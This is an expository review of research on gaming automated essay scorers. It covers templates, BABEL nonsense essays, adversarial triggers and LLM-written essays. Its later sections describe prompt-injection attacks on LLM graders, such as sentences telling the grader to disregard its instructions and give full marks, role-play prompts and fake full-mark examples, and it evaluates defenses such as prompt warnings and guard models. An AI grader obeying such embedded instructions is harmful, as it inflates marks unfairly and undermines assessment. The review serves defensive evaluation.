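In a test on 106 answers, the filter caught 32 of the 55 (58%) that raters had labeled as heavily templated and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. With so few answers, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 6%. Some of the missed answers used templates that weren't on the list. The labels are also uncertain. In a separate exercise with 4,000 answers, two raters agreed only 77% of the time on whether a template was present. Raters often gave a template the benefit of the doubt at first and recognized it only after several more candidates had used the same words.

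After Pearson released the filter, the share of answers it flagged fell steadily. The company looked at recent answers and at social media, where people were complaining that the "algorithm had changed", and concluded that candidates had switched to new templates rather than stopped using them. Detections jumped after each update to the filter, then fell again. Pearson withheld the percentages and dates, so readers can't tell how much protection an update gave or how long it lasted.

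The candidates were attacking the scorer and its filter together, with real marks at stake, and they shared what they learned. This is much closer to an adaptive attack than the pilot was, although no one ran it as an experiment. The filter changed what gaming required. Online advice increasingly warned that a template alone would not earn a high mark, and that candidates had to write about the topic, fill the gaps with more than single words, and avoid errors in what they added. Some of that is real language skill, which deserves credit on an English test. But a language model can supply much the same things before the exam by writing a template for one candidate that appears on no list of known templates.

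## People who try to beat a scorer they understand

Pearson's candidates worked out for themselves how to get around its filter, but in an earlier ETS study, *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told a group of writers how e-rater scored essays and asked them to write some that it would mark too high or too low. According to Cahill and colleagues, the writers were experts in writing, language technology and related fields, and human experts also marked the essays. The writers found it easier to push a score up than down. Some repeated the same paragraphs, while others varied their sentence structure or added connectives and sophisticated vocabulary.

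According to an annotated bibliography from the National Council of Teachers of English, human readers came within one point of each other on 92% of the essays, but e-rater came within one point of the readers on only 65%. Some essays that repeated whole paragraphs got a 6, the top mark.

E-rater's misses include essays it scored too low, so fewer than 35% of the essays gained two or more undeserved points. But a student who heard about the results would copy only the tactic of repeating paragraphs.

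The attackers in this test were informed, but the test was probably not adaptive, because Cahill and colleagues describe no step in which the writers revised an essay after seeing its score. The relevant defense also came later. According to *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), the study led ETS to add flags for essays of this kind to later versions. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) still cited only one published study of essays written in bad faith, so nobody seems to have published a second round with the new flags switched on.

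Attali and Burstein describe the writers as students and teachers, which doesn't match the other accounts. This matters because defenders of machine scoring came to argue that experts could fool the machines but students could not.

### BABEL and the filter ETS built for it

In *BABEL Generator*, Les Perelman set out to test that argument with a computer program, "something less intelligent than any student". Perelman, who ran writing programs at MIT and Tulane University, built it in 2014 with three undergraduates, meeting once a week for four weeks. They based the design largely on Attali and Burstein's published description of e-rater's features. The program takes one to three keywords and produces grammatical sentences full of long, rare words. One essay that earned a 6 contained the sentence "The neuron by pedant catalyzes neutrinoes to transmit information."

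Perelman paid to submit the essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, so he saw e-rater's score each time. He lists the length and score of 38 essays, half of them on each of the two GRE writing tasks. Sorted by length, they came out like this:

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 949 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950 to 998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

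All 38 essays were the same kind of nonsense, so length probably accounts for most of the difference in scores. To make the longer ones, Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and randomly mixed their paragraphs. All of these essays were under 1,000 words. One further essay, at 1,071 words, got a zero and a notice that it was too long to score accurately, and an attacker can use this kind of explanation to work out what to change.

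No human rater marked the BABEL essays, though it is hard to imagine one giving them more than the minimum. They would have scored much lower on the real GRE, which combined human and machine scoring. Perelman's 2020 article, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes the ETS rules. The final score was the average of one human score and e-rater's if the two closely agreed. If they didn't, a second person read the essay and e-rater's score was not used. A human score of 1 would therefore have ruled out e-rater's 6. E-rater could still have raised a score slightly, since a human 3 and a machine 4 might count as agreement and average 3.5.

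Cahill and colleagues generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and its existing flags caught none of them. A 2016 version with new features for grammar and coherence gave more 3s on three of the tasks, but scores changed little on the other two.

Since the scorer still overrated the essays, ETS added a filter. The filter is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it uses e-rater's twelve feature values instead of the text. Cahill and colleagues trained it on four-fifths of the BABEL essays and a similar number of real ones. They chose real essays with similar e-rater scores so that the filter could not identify BABEL essays by their high scores alone. On the remaining fifth, it correctly classified all 21,851 BABEL essays and 19,409 real ones.

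That test was easier than it sounds. The researchers split the essays at random, so the training and test sets shared the same questions and keywords. BABEL's vocabulary is also so extreme that one feature would nearly have been enough. For each feature, Cahill and colleagues measured how far apart the two groups were with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = maxᵥ |F_B(v) − F_R(v)|

F_B(v) is the share of BABEL essays whose value on the feature is v or less, and F_R(v) is the same share for real essays. D is 0 when the two groups have identical distributions and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For vocabulary sophistication, D was 1.00 on all five tasks, so a single cutoff on that feature would have separated the groups almost perfectly. The filter may therefore have learned to recognize strange words more than nonsense.

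The paper's summary reports 76 flags for real essays, but this seems to be an undercount. The paper's breakdown by task adds up to 90, and 76 is the figure for one task alone. Human raters had given 89 of the 90 flagged essays a score of 1 or judged them unscorable.

One flagged essay discusses "characteristic predators" where "natural predators" would fit, and the "perusing" section of the test where "reading" would. It reads as if software had replaced words with synonyms in somebody else's answer, and a candidate had then memorized the result. If so, the filter caught a kind of gaming it wasn't built to detect. But one possible case is little evidence of how often it would do so, and Cahill and colleagues tested it only on BABEL output and essays from real tests.

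They acknowledge that BABEL essays may be easier to spot than essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text, but doubt that such mixtures would fool a scorer as well. They cite an ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman replies that 5% of a 200-word essay is only 10 words.

Neither side reports tests of anything between those 10 words and a whole essay of nonsense, where a student with a memorized word list would probably fall. The obvious experiment is to replace 10%, 20% and 40% of the words in honest essays, have people mark the results, and check whether the score rises at levels too low to trigger the filter. ETS had the essays, scorer and filter needed to run it.

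Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096, depending on the task, and real essays between 0.103 and 0.135. On the task with the lowest real average, where candidates summarize two sources, the scores of the two groups overlapped considerably. This measure should catch more kinds of nonsense than the filter, since it does not depend on rare words, but it would probably miss empty writing that keeps repeating the words of the topic.

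In his reply, Perelman predicts that e-rater "almost certainly" won't detect students who pad their essays and memorize long words. That seems plausible for padding, since the BABEL filter was built to detect something else, but he reports no new submissions to test this. He says ETS would let him use e-rater for research only if it could review his publications and remove references to the company. He calls this censorship, which ETS denies. In December 2023, ETS obtained a patent on the method that Cahill and colleagues devised. Nobody seems to have published an attack on e-rater with the BABEL filter running.

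### Learning from the scores alone

Perelman's team had a published description of e-rater to work from. Students using a classroom grader may see only their marks, but they can submit several essays and compare results. Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, simulated what such students might learn, without any student participants.

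The researchers used Portuguese essays in the style of ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam. ENEM essays receive 0 to 200 points for each of five skills, for a maximum of 1,000. The researchers fitted a simple regression to human marks using 72 measurable features of the text, as a stand-in for the rules of thumb that students might develop. The shares of adverbs and adjectives were among the strongest predictors. The researchers then wrote nine essays consisting of lists of such words or of one sentence repeated many times.

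Two of the graders, a BERT model and Phi-3 (a small language model trained further on marked essays), gave the nine essays almost no marks for the fifth skill, which concerns the conclusion. So the researchers wrote a tenth essay, which repeats the same text in seven paragraphs. The text urges the government to pass laws against "these horrendous problems" and the police to arrest offenders, but never names a problem. The table shows the total marks for four of the ten essays. The Gemini model (1.5 Flash) had instructions to apply the exam's criteria but no training on marked essays.

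| Fabricated essay | Regression | BERT | Phi-3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of 12 adjectives | 800 | 360 | 240 | 640 |
| The same list in each of four paragraphs | 800 | 440 | 440 | 400 |
| One sentence full of adjectives, 40 times | 920 | 640 | 240 | 0 |
| A generic conclusion in seven paragraphs | 800 | 800 | 560 | 160 |

Silveira and colleagues count 600 as a pass, since Brazilian schools usually require 6 or 7 out of 10. Four of the ten essays passed with BERT, one with Gemini and none with Phi-3. BERT's score of 800 was in effect its maximum, because its training data contained few perfect marks. No essay passed with both BERT and Gemini. BERT gave higher scores to longer essays even when the length came from repetition, while Gemini marked down repetition but scored a bare list generously. A student would therefore need to know which kind of grader was in use, which a few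 trial submissions would probably reveal.

The simulated students get slightly more information than the final score they are supposed to see, because the tenth essay depended on knowing the mark for the fifth skill. The graders were also not very accurate on honest work. Their QWK with human marks ranged from 0.22 to 0.61, depending on the grader and the skill, so these results may overstate how easily a better scorer could be gamed.

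No human rater marked the fabricated essays, and no filter was running, unlike in Singla and colleagues' pilot with 20 college graduates. All ten were either very short or highly repetitive, so rules like those Texas uses for short and duplicated answers would probably have caught them.

A more careful student could get around those rules by writing seven different generic paragraphs instead of copying one. Silveira and colleagues didn't test this, but when they gave Gemini only the first paragraph of the tenth essay, it gave a score of 440. It gave the full essay, with seven copies, 160. So for Gemini, the repetition did more harm than the lack of content.

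### Gaming on live tests

People who try to game a live test have real marks at stake, but it is usually unclear who they are. The evidence from the GRE is indirect. Perelman quotes a 2012 study in which ETS researchers found that e-rater scored issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. The researchers suggested that coaching schools might be part of the reason. A human rater may give a long memorized passage a low mark for being somewhat off-topic, but e-rater would reward its grammar and structure.

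Perelman offers another explanation. E-rater misses about half of the errors people make with "a" and "the", which may inflate the scores of native Mandarin speakers without any gaming. The average also doesn't measure how many people benefited. A half-point gap could mean that every candidate gained half a point, or that one in six gained three points. Searching the essays for long passages that recur across candidates would help separate these possibilities.

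Human readers sometimes notice shared templates without looking for them. In the early 1980s, readers of placement essays at Brooklyn College found a batch in which every paragraph used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order. Any one of those essays might have seemed merely stiff on its own. Pearson's raters also noticed templates this way. Templates are probably harder to notice when essays are divided among many raters, because each rater sees fewer copies.

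The most recent evidence of gaming on a live test comes from Pearson's *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*. Online forums, social media influencers and test preparation companies promote templates for Pearson's English exam. Most of the people using them probably know very little about the scorer, because somebody else has studied it for them. Candidates also combine pieces of several templates, so Pearson's filter breaks each template into smaller parts before looking for matches.

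This makes the old distinction between experts and students less useful, because even if it takes an expert to find a trick, a student can buy it or learn it from a video.

### Why successful gaming goes uncounted

If a test receives N answers, a share g of them are gamed, and the filter catches a share r of those, then the number of correct flags is

flags = N × g × r

Testing organizations see how many answers their filter flags, but they don't directly see how common gaming is (g) or what share of it the filter catches (r). Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers rely heavily on templates, and the filter catches 58% of them, as Pearson's did in its small test. It flags 290. If candidates switch to unfamiliar templates and the catch rate falls to 20%, it flags 100, even though just as many people are gaming the test. It would also flag 100 if the catch rate stayed at 58% and the number of people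 gaming the test fell to about 170. When Pearson's own detections fell, it had to work out which of these had happened.

Routine checks may not help, because they often leave out the answers that got past the filter. Before releasing a version of the filter, Pearson has people label a sample of the answers it flags, to make sure nobody loses marks unfairly. This helps protect honest candidates, but it can't find gamed answers that the filter missed.

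Comparing human and machine marks can reveal some of the missing cases, as it did with the GRE essays from China. But if an essay fools both the human rater and the machine, there is no disagreement to investigate. And when a testing organization stops having people mark most essays, it can no longer make the comparison for those essays.

Other biases instead make gaming look more effective than it is. Influencers who sell templates have a reason to exaggerate how well the templates work, and a candidate who used one and got a high mark might have earned it without the template. The complaints that Pearson found online are decent evidence that people were trying to game its test, but much weaker evidence that they were succeeding.

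A random sample of answers that the filter passed would give a better estimate. In the example above, after the switch to new templates, 400 of the 9,900 answers that the filter passed are gamed, or about 4%, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 gamed answers. To recognize them, the raters would need to know the templates in circulation at the time.

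## Manipulating graders built on language models

Checks for duplicated text, off-topic answers and templates exist because older scorers reward things that a careful rater would not. A newer scorer that ignored padding and penalized irrelevance might not need these checks. Two recent studies tried similar tricks on newer scorers and got opposite results on the simplest one, repeating the text.

### Repetition, filler and wrong answers

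Ravindran and Choi altered every PERSUADE 2.0 test essay and ran the results through their DeBERTa scorer. When they pasted in a second copy of the essay, its mark rose by 0.93 points on average on the 1–6 scale. With a third copy, the total rise was 1.28. Nearly 80% of the doubled essays gained at least one point, and about 40% of the tripled ones gained two. The average rise depended on the mark that human raters had given the original:

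| Human mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Three copies | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.33 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

Essays marked 2 to 4 gained the most, and those already marked 6 gained little or nothing. Nobody marked the repeated essays by hand, but a second copy seems unlikely to deserve extra credit.

Other tricks failed. Ravindran and Choi ranked words by how much more often they appeared in essays marked 4 to 6 than in essays marked 1 to 3, then added ten of the top 100 to each essay. The average mark fell by 0.09. Adding three sentences of pompous, abstract filler lowered it by 0.05. They suggest that the scorer detects added words that don't fit the topic. But the filler was only 26 words long, while adding a second copy of the essay doubles its length, so length could explain much of the difference. Adding several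 hundred words of filler would separate the two explanations, as would padding that stays on topic, which they didn't try.

Sentence order also seemed not to affect the score, which changed by an average of only −0.06 when the program shuffled the text. However, the program moved whole blocks separated by line breaks, so sentences within a block stayed in order, and an essay without line breaks wasn't altered at all. Scrambling individual words lowered the score by 2.10 points.

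Ravindran and Choi describe the study as preliminary and note that simple software can detect duplicated text. They did not run such a check, and nobody tried to evade one by rewording the copies.

In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan found that repetition lowered the marks their system gave. GPT-5 models judge which relevant behaviors an answer shows, and a regression turns those judgments into a mark from 1 to 5. The system scores a test in which students say how they would handle a situation, such as a dispute between two friends leading a group project. The test is meant to measure skills such as collaboration, so the system should ignore spelling, grammar and vocabulary.

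The researchers altered 545 answers, chosen to cover the whole range of marks, and scored them again. The last column gives Cohen's d, the change in the average mark divided by the standard deviation of the marks.

| Change | Average length in words | Average mark | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
| Answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
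| Restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock promise to be respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 54 | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 54 | 1.69 | −1.33 |

The design probably explains the result for repetition, because the regression works from judgments about behavior and a second copy of an answer shows no new behavior. A scorer that learns directly from whole essays, like DeBERTa, has nothing similar to keep length from affecting the mark.

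The stock promise added only 0.17 points, but the standard deviation fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weaker answers gained more than stronger ones. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such sentence and recommend further work on memorized phrases, alone and in combination.

The off-topic results also leave some room for gaming. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers that ranged from poor to excellent with another question about the same skill, the answers still averaged 2.38. A student who memorized an excellent answer about collaboration would probably do better. Even when the new question tested a different skill, only 35% of the answers got the lowest mark. Walsh and Ivan therefore see value in separate flags for unusual answers, so even this system doesn't make the older filters unnecessary.

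Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test. The test is mainly a low-stakes one for giving students feedback, and its answers are much shorter than essays. A scorer for an English exam would have to reward some of the language skills that this scorer is designed to ignore. The researchers also chose their manipulations in advance, as Ravindran and Choi did, and did not search for phrases that the system overrates. Other LLM graders may have different weaknesses. In the Brazilian experiment by Silveira and colleagues, Gemini marked down repetition but gave a short list of adjectives a passing mark.

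### From hidden quirks to plain instructions

Attackers could already fool neural graders with small additions before large language models came into use. Filighera (2022) got graders built on BERT and T5 to accept wrong short answers by inserting adjectives and adverbs where they would read naturally. The attack needed no access to the graders' internals and lowered their accuracy by 10 to 22 percentage points. People found the altered answers less natural, but apparently not suspicious. In earlier work, Filighera and other colleagues had looked for triggers that work on short answers, and some of these would have let a student pass an exam with a 50% pass mark without answering any question correctly.

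These attacks exploit quirks that a grader picked up in training, and someone has to find those quirks first. With an LLM grader, a student can skip that search and write instructions to the grader into the answer, an attack called prompt injection.

Estonia plans to move its basic-school leaving exams onto computers in 2027. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested language models on essays from a trial exam. In a side experiment, they tried a simple manipulation, adding one sentence to each of 100 essays by ninth graders that told the grader to disregard its instructions and give the highest mark. The grader, GPT-4.1, marked nine criteria separately, for a maximum of 27 points.

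Every essay gained at least 2 points, with an average gain of 6.43 and a maximum of 16. Without the added sentence, GPT-4.1 gave the full set of ninth-grade essays about 17.8 points on average, leaving about 9.2 to gain. If the 100 essays were typical of that set, the sentence raised their scores by about 70% of the available points on average.

Karjus and colleagues gave the grader no protection, and they describe the experiment as small and unsystematic. They expect a person checking the marks would probably notice the sentence. In the system they propose, people remain responsible for every final mark, partly to comply with European law. This protection is much weaker on a test where people never see most answers.

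In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more models but no defenses. They attacked seven openly available models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that judged whether short answers were correct. Four of the five datasets contained math problems answered by 42 language models instead of students, and the fifth contained science questions.

One of their attacks automatically searches for a string of 20 tokens. Like Singla and colleagues' search for triggers, it uses the grader's gradients, and it runs for up to 500 rounds. Its average success rate was 15% to 28%, depending on the dataset. The search needs access to the model's internals, which a student would have for an open model but not for a commercial one.

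The other attack is a fixed sentence that asks the grader to play a role in which it must call the answer correct. It requires no access and succeeded 38% to 49% of the time on average, although models differed enormously:

| Grader | Success of the role-play sentence across the five datasets |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, without instruction training | 0.3–8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with instruction training | 53–81% |
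| Qwen2.5-14B, with instruction training | 98–99.9% |

The first two rows show the same model before and after training to follow instructions, and the sentence seems to work largely by exploiting that ability. The larger Qwen model resisted the search fairly well, with success rates of 2% to 14%, so resistance to one attack was a poor predictor of resistance to the other.

Students would probably do worse than these averages suggest. The researchers generally added the attack text to the complete grading prompt, including the question and model solution, but a student controls only the answer. On problems from China's college entrance exam, the role-play sentence succeeded 49% of the time at the end of the whole prompt and 15% to 30% of the time next to the student's answer. In part of the research, they also tried to turn correct verdicts into incorrect ones, which would not help a student.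 They did this so that the grader's overall accuracy would change less and the attack would be harder to notice.

### Testing the defenses against instructions

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker roughly the access a student would have in *Important You should give me full credits!*. The attacker saw final scores but did not know the model, its prompt or the marking criteria, and had to use the same text on every question. The researchers collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, chemistry, earth science and essay writing. Students in grades 7 to 10 wrote the essays, which were scored from 0 to 3.

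They used three kinds of attack:

- **Handwritten text.** Short passages claim that the marking criteria or question have changed, or tell the grader to be lenient.
- **Automated refinement.** A second language model writes the attack, sees how it changes the scores on practice questions, and tries to improve it.
- **Fake examples.** The student places 32 invented answers before their own, each with full marks and a glowing justification. They resemble the samples that developers often use to show a grader how to mark.

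An attack counted as successful if it raised the answer's score. If f is the grader, aᵢ an honest answer and aᵢ′ the same answer with the attack added, the success rate over N answers is

success rate = (1/N) × (number of answers for which f(aᵢ′) > f(aᵢ))

The success rate averaged 56.9% over five graders and all the attacks. LLM graders can give the same answer different marks on different runs, and a chance rise counts as a success, so small differences mean little. The larger effects are clear. On essays, the handwritten attacks raised 89% of Gemini 3 Flash's marks, by an average of 0.9 points on the four-point scale. They raised all of Llama 3.1-8B's marks, by 1.2 points on average. They raised only 9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's marks, with almost no average gain, but the fake examples raised 72%.

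Li, Filippov and colleagues then tested two defenses. The first was a warning in the grader's own prompt, for example telling it to ignore any instructions in the student's answer. The second was a guard model, a separate program that reads the answer first and rejects it if it appears to contain an attack. The table shows the remaining success rates with PIGuard, the best guard they tested:

| Grader | Handwritten, with warning | Handwritten, with guard | Fake examples, with warning | Fake examples, with guard |
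|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

The warnings changed honest students' marks by less than 1%, but the attacks often still worked more than half the time. Karjus and colleagues propose a similar rule as protection, but these results suggest that it would not be enough by itself.

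A warning's position may matter. The researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, inside Qwen3-4B. A warning before the student's answer, telling the model to treat the answer as untrusted, cut attention to the attack by about 55%. Two warnings placed after the answer cut it by 28% and 32%. This evidence comes from one small model and is indirect, because less attention to an attack does not necessarily mean a fairer mark.

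The guard did much better than the warnings, but the table overstates how well it did on essays. PIGuard caught practically all the handwritten attacks on the other three sets of questions, but only about three-quarters of those on essays. Its catch rate on essays was about the same for all three attacks, so the misses may have more to do with the essays than with the type of attack. The guard may miss more attacks on essays because a short attack is a smaller part of a long answer. If it misses 23% of attacked essays and Gemini overrates 89% of those, about a fifth of attacked essays still get inflated scores.

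The reported figures imply that PIGuard rejected at most about 0.6% of the honest essays, though on a large test a person would still need to review the essays it flagged.

A second guard caught 96% of the handwritten attacks, but only 6.5% of the automatically refined ones and 3.3% of the fake examples. The handwritten attacks follow familiar patterns, whereas the fake examples contain no command. Earlier filters had the same problem with unfamiliar tricks.

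A word limit would probably stop the full attack. The student essays were 150 to 550 words long, while 32 fake examples would probably run to more than 2,000, judging by the sample the researchers print. Nobody could type that much during a normal exam anyway. The researchers tested neither a limit nor a shorter set of examples. But the handwritten attacks are only a sentence or two, so a student could easily memorize one.

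None of these attacks was adaptive. The researchers varied how much the defender knew about the attack, and some warnings described the attacks explicitly, but the researchers don't report changing any attack to get past a warning or guard. The automated attacker practiced on an undefended Gemini grader and generally did worse than the handwritten text. Li, Filippov and colleagues think it did worse because it could learn from a score how well an attempt did but not why it failed.

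They could have run the same refinement with the guard switched on, treating every flagged answer as a failure. PIGuard is an off-the-shelf program, so an attacker could test answers against it before submitting one. Nasr and colleagues' success against twelve defenses for language models gives some reason to expect the guard would do worse in such a test.

The paper also criticizes *GradingAttack* for assuming that attackers can tailor their text to each question, which students usually can't do in an exam. This objection is fair for the search for a 20-token string, but less fair for the role-play sentence, which is the same for every question, so students could memorize it.

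### Persuasive prose with nothing to remove

An inserted instruction leaves the student's own answer intact, so in principle a filter can remove the instruction and send the answer to the grader. Li, Filippov and colleagues' calculation assumes the two can be separated. For every attack the guard caught, they restored the mark the answer had earned without the attack. They note that separating the answer from the inserted text in practice would take extra work.

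Content-poor prose contains no command, fake example or claim about the marking criteria. Every sentence is part of the answer, so there is no injected text to remove. A guard that catches all prompt injections would still let such an essay through. It should do so, because an honest weak essay looks much the same.

Some evidence suggests that wording alone can influence a language model's marks. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect math solutions and asked 14 models to score them. Math is a useful test because persuasive wording cannot make a wrong solution right. All 14 models were susceptible. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but persuasive wording still raised its scores by up to 4.2%. For an essay that deserves a 3, a rise of that size would be about an eighth of a point, which may not change a rounded mark.

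Defenses that discount persuasive language are hard to apply to essays because persuading the reader is often part of the task. A grader that ignored all persuasive wording might underrate a good argumentative essay, and a filter for such wording would flag some of the best essays along with the empty ones. The grader needs to ignore confident wording that takes the place of reasons, which is harder to define than an instruction to award full marks.

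*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) studied language models that review scientific papers. Rewriting a paper's style generally raised its scores on most aspects of quality, although some, including originality and clarity, changed less. The study attributes the smaller effects to the meaning staying mostly intact. But style can legitimately matter in a review, so some of the increase may have been deserved. Research papers are also much longer and more technical than student essays.

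In a similar test, Walsh and Ivan had a language model rewrite each student answer at a higher or lower reading level while keeping its meaning. Reading level is a US school grade calculated from words per sentence and syllables per word. Raising the average from grade 10.5 to 13.2 increased the average mark from 3.11 to 3.22, and lowering it to grade 3.2 reduced the mark to 2.89. Complicated wording helped a little, even though the system was designed to ignore it. On a test of English, some of that gain would be deserved.

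Among the experiments here, Walsh and Ivan's study comes closest to testing content-poor writing. It added a restatement of the scenario to students' real answers. The restatement was fluent and on topic but contributed nothing new, and it made the answers 77% longer without raising the average mark. This is encouraging, especially compared with the effect of repetition on the DeBERTa scorer. But the GPT-5 models still had real content to judge. Walsh and Ivan did not test padding alone, which is what a student with nothing to say would submit.

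## Essays written by large language models

Instead of padding an essay by hand, a student can have a large language model write the whole essay, polish a weak draft, or rewrite a draft repeatedly in response to a scorer's marks. An essay written entirely by a good model may deserve a high mark, so the main problem is false authorship. Polishing improves the language but may leave the ideas weak. Rewriting in response to the marks is an adaptive attack if the scorer's defenses are active.

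### Whole essays on the GRE

The best evidence on whole essays comes from ETS. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) gave ten language models from 2023 and 2024 two published GRE issue questions, one on whether governments should fund scientific research with unclear consequences and one on whether a society's major cities reveal its most important characteristics. The only added instruction was to write about 500 words. Each model wrote 100 essays on each question, for 2,000 in all. Professional GRE raters, who did not know that any of the essays were machine-written, scored them from 0 to 6, and then e-rater scored them.

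| Model | Human raters | E-rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 |
| Llama (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater overrated the essays from all ten models. Without the original Llama, the average gap is 0.61 points, similar to the gap ETS once found for issue essays from mainland China.

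The original Llama is the most relevant case for gaming. Human raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. By e-rater's measures, these essays were as grammatical as human ones and had fewer errors in punctuation and word usage. Zhong and colleagues don't describe what was wrong with them. A low GRE mark can mean that an essay gives few reasons or that it ignores the question, so these essays weren't necessarily content-poor in the sense used here. Still, e-rater generally scored them well above human raters, even though nobody had designed them to fool it.

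The GRE's rule for combining marks would normally discard e-rater's mark for essays like these. But for GPT-4o's essays, the human and machine marks are usually close enough to be averaged, and the writer would gain about a third of a point.

E-rater's features explain much of this. On its scale for mechanics, which covers punctuation and capitalization, zero means no errors. Human GRE essays averaged −0.103, and GPT-4o's averaged −0.050. GPT-4o also made about half as many usage errors, such as wrong articles, and used longer words (an average of 5.9 letters, compared with 5.1).

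Human writers scored higher than nine of the ten models on "development", which e-rater measures as the logarithm of the average length of an essay's segments. It measures organization as the logarithm of the number of segments. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4o wrote about 12 segments of 44 words, and human writers about 8 segments of 73 words. The higher development score therefore means that people wrote more on each point, which is at best an indirect sign that they had more to say about it.

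Hao, one of the researchers, gives a general explanation. E-rater learned its weights from human essays, in which good language usually goes with good reasoning. A little algebra shows what happens when the two come apart. Let L be the quality of an essay's language and R the quality of its reasoning, both measured in standard deviations from the human average. Suppose the essay deserves aL + bR points above or below the average mark, and that L and R have a correlation of ρ among human writers. A scorer that can measure only L will learn

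predicted difference from the average = (a + bρ) × L

and its error on any one essay is

inflation = b × (ρL − R)

This error averages out to zero among human writers. But with invented values of a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, the scorer adds 1.2 points to a machine-written essay with excellent language (L = 2) and average reasoning (R = 0), when the essay deserves 0.6. If the reasoning is one standard deviation below average (R = −1), the inflation grows from 0.6 to 1.1 points.

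The 2025 revision of the study, *AI-generated Essays*, recommends adding features that capture deeper thinking and recalibrating the weights. In the example, a feature that measured R would remove the error. Cutting the weight on language from 0.6 to 0.3 would also give the essay with average reasoning the right mark, but it would make the scorer less accurate on honest essays, where good language is a useful clue to reasoning the scorer can't measure.

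The models in this study are now more than two years old, and each received one simple prompt. Zhong and colleagues point out that a different prompt could change the quality of the essays dramatically. No one seems to have asked a current model to write fluent but poorly argued essays, then compared how humans and machines score them.

### When human raters also prefer machine prose

The ETS raters marked the machine essays lower than e-rater did, but human raters can also score such essays highly. In *AI, write an essay for me*, Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) had secondary-school teachers rate essays on 90 topics. The students' essays came from an online forum where non-native speakers ask for feedback. Two versions of ChatGPT wrote the others from a one-line prompt asking for about 200 words. Teachers rated both versions above the students on every criterion. Length can't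 explain the higher ratings, since the students' essays averaged about 339 words and ChatGPT's about 250.

For *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature mark six student essays and 24 machine-written ones against 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The machine essays averaged 71.79 and the student essays 53.44. Two formal criteria, spelling norms and suitable register, accounted for 8.19 points of the 18.35-point lead. Students did better on creativity of content, averaging 4.44 points, while the four models averaged between 0.56 and 2.78.

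The sample is very small, and the readers agreed poorly about creativity. They had also helped write the marking criteria after learning which essays in an earlier set were machine-written. The breakdown is still useful. Half the points were for expression, so a cleanly written essay with ordinary ideas could score well without any reader error.

### Do LLM graders favor machine prose?

An LLM grader might judge reasoning better than e-rater can, but it might also favor text that resembles its own. Measuring that preference takes four averages. If m is the machine's mark, h is the human mark, A stands for AI-written essays and S for student essays, then

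preference = [m(A) − h(A)] − [m(S) − h(S)]

Some graders give all essays higher marks than human raters do, so a high mark for a model-written essay doesn't by itself show a preference for such essays. In the Estonian study by Karjus and colleagues, a language model gave 20 essays by GPT-4.1 an average of 26.95 out of 27. It gave the students' essays an average of 18.2, which was 4.25 points above the human raters' average of 13.95. The grader therefore favored the GPT-4.1 essays only if human raters would have given them less than about 22.7.

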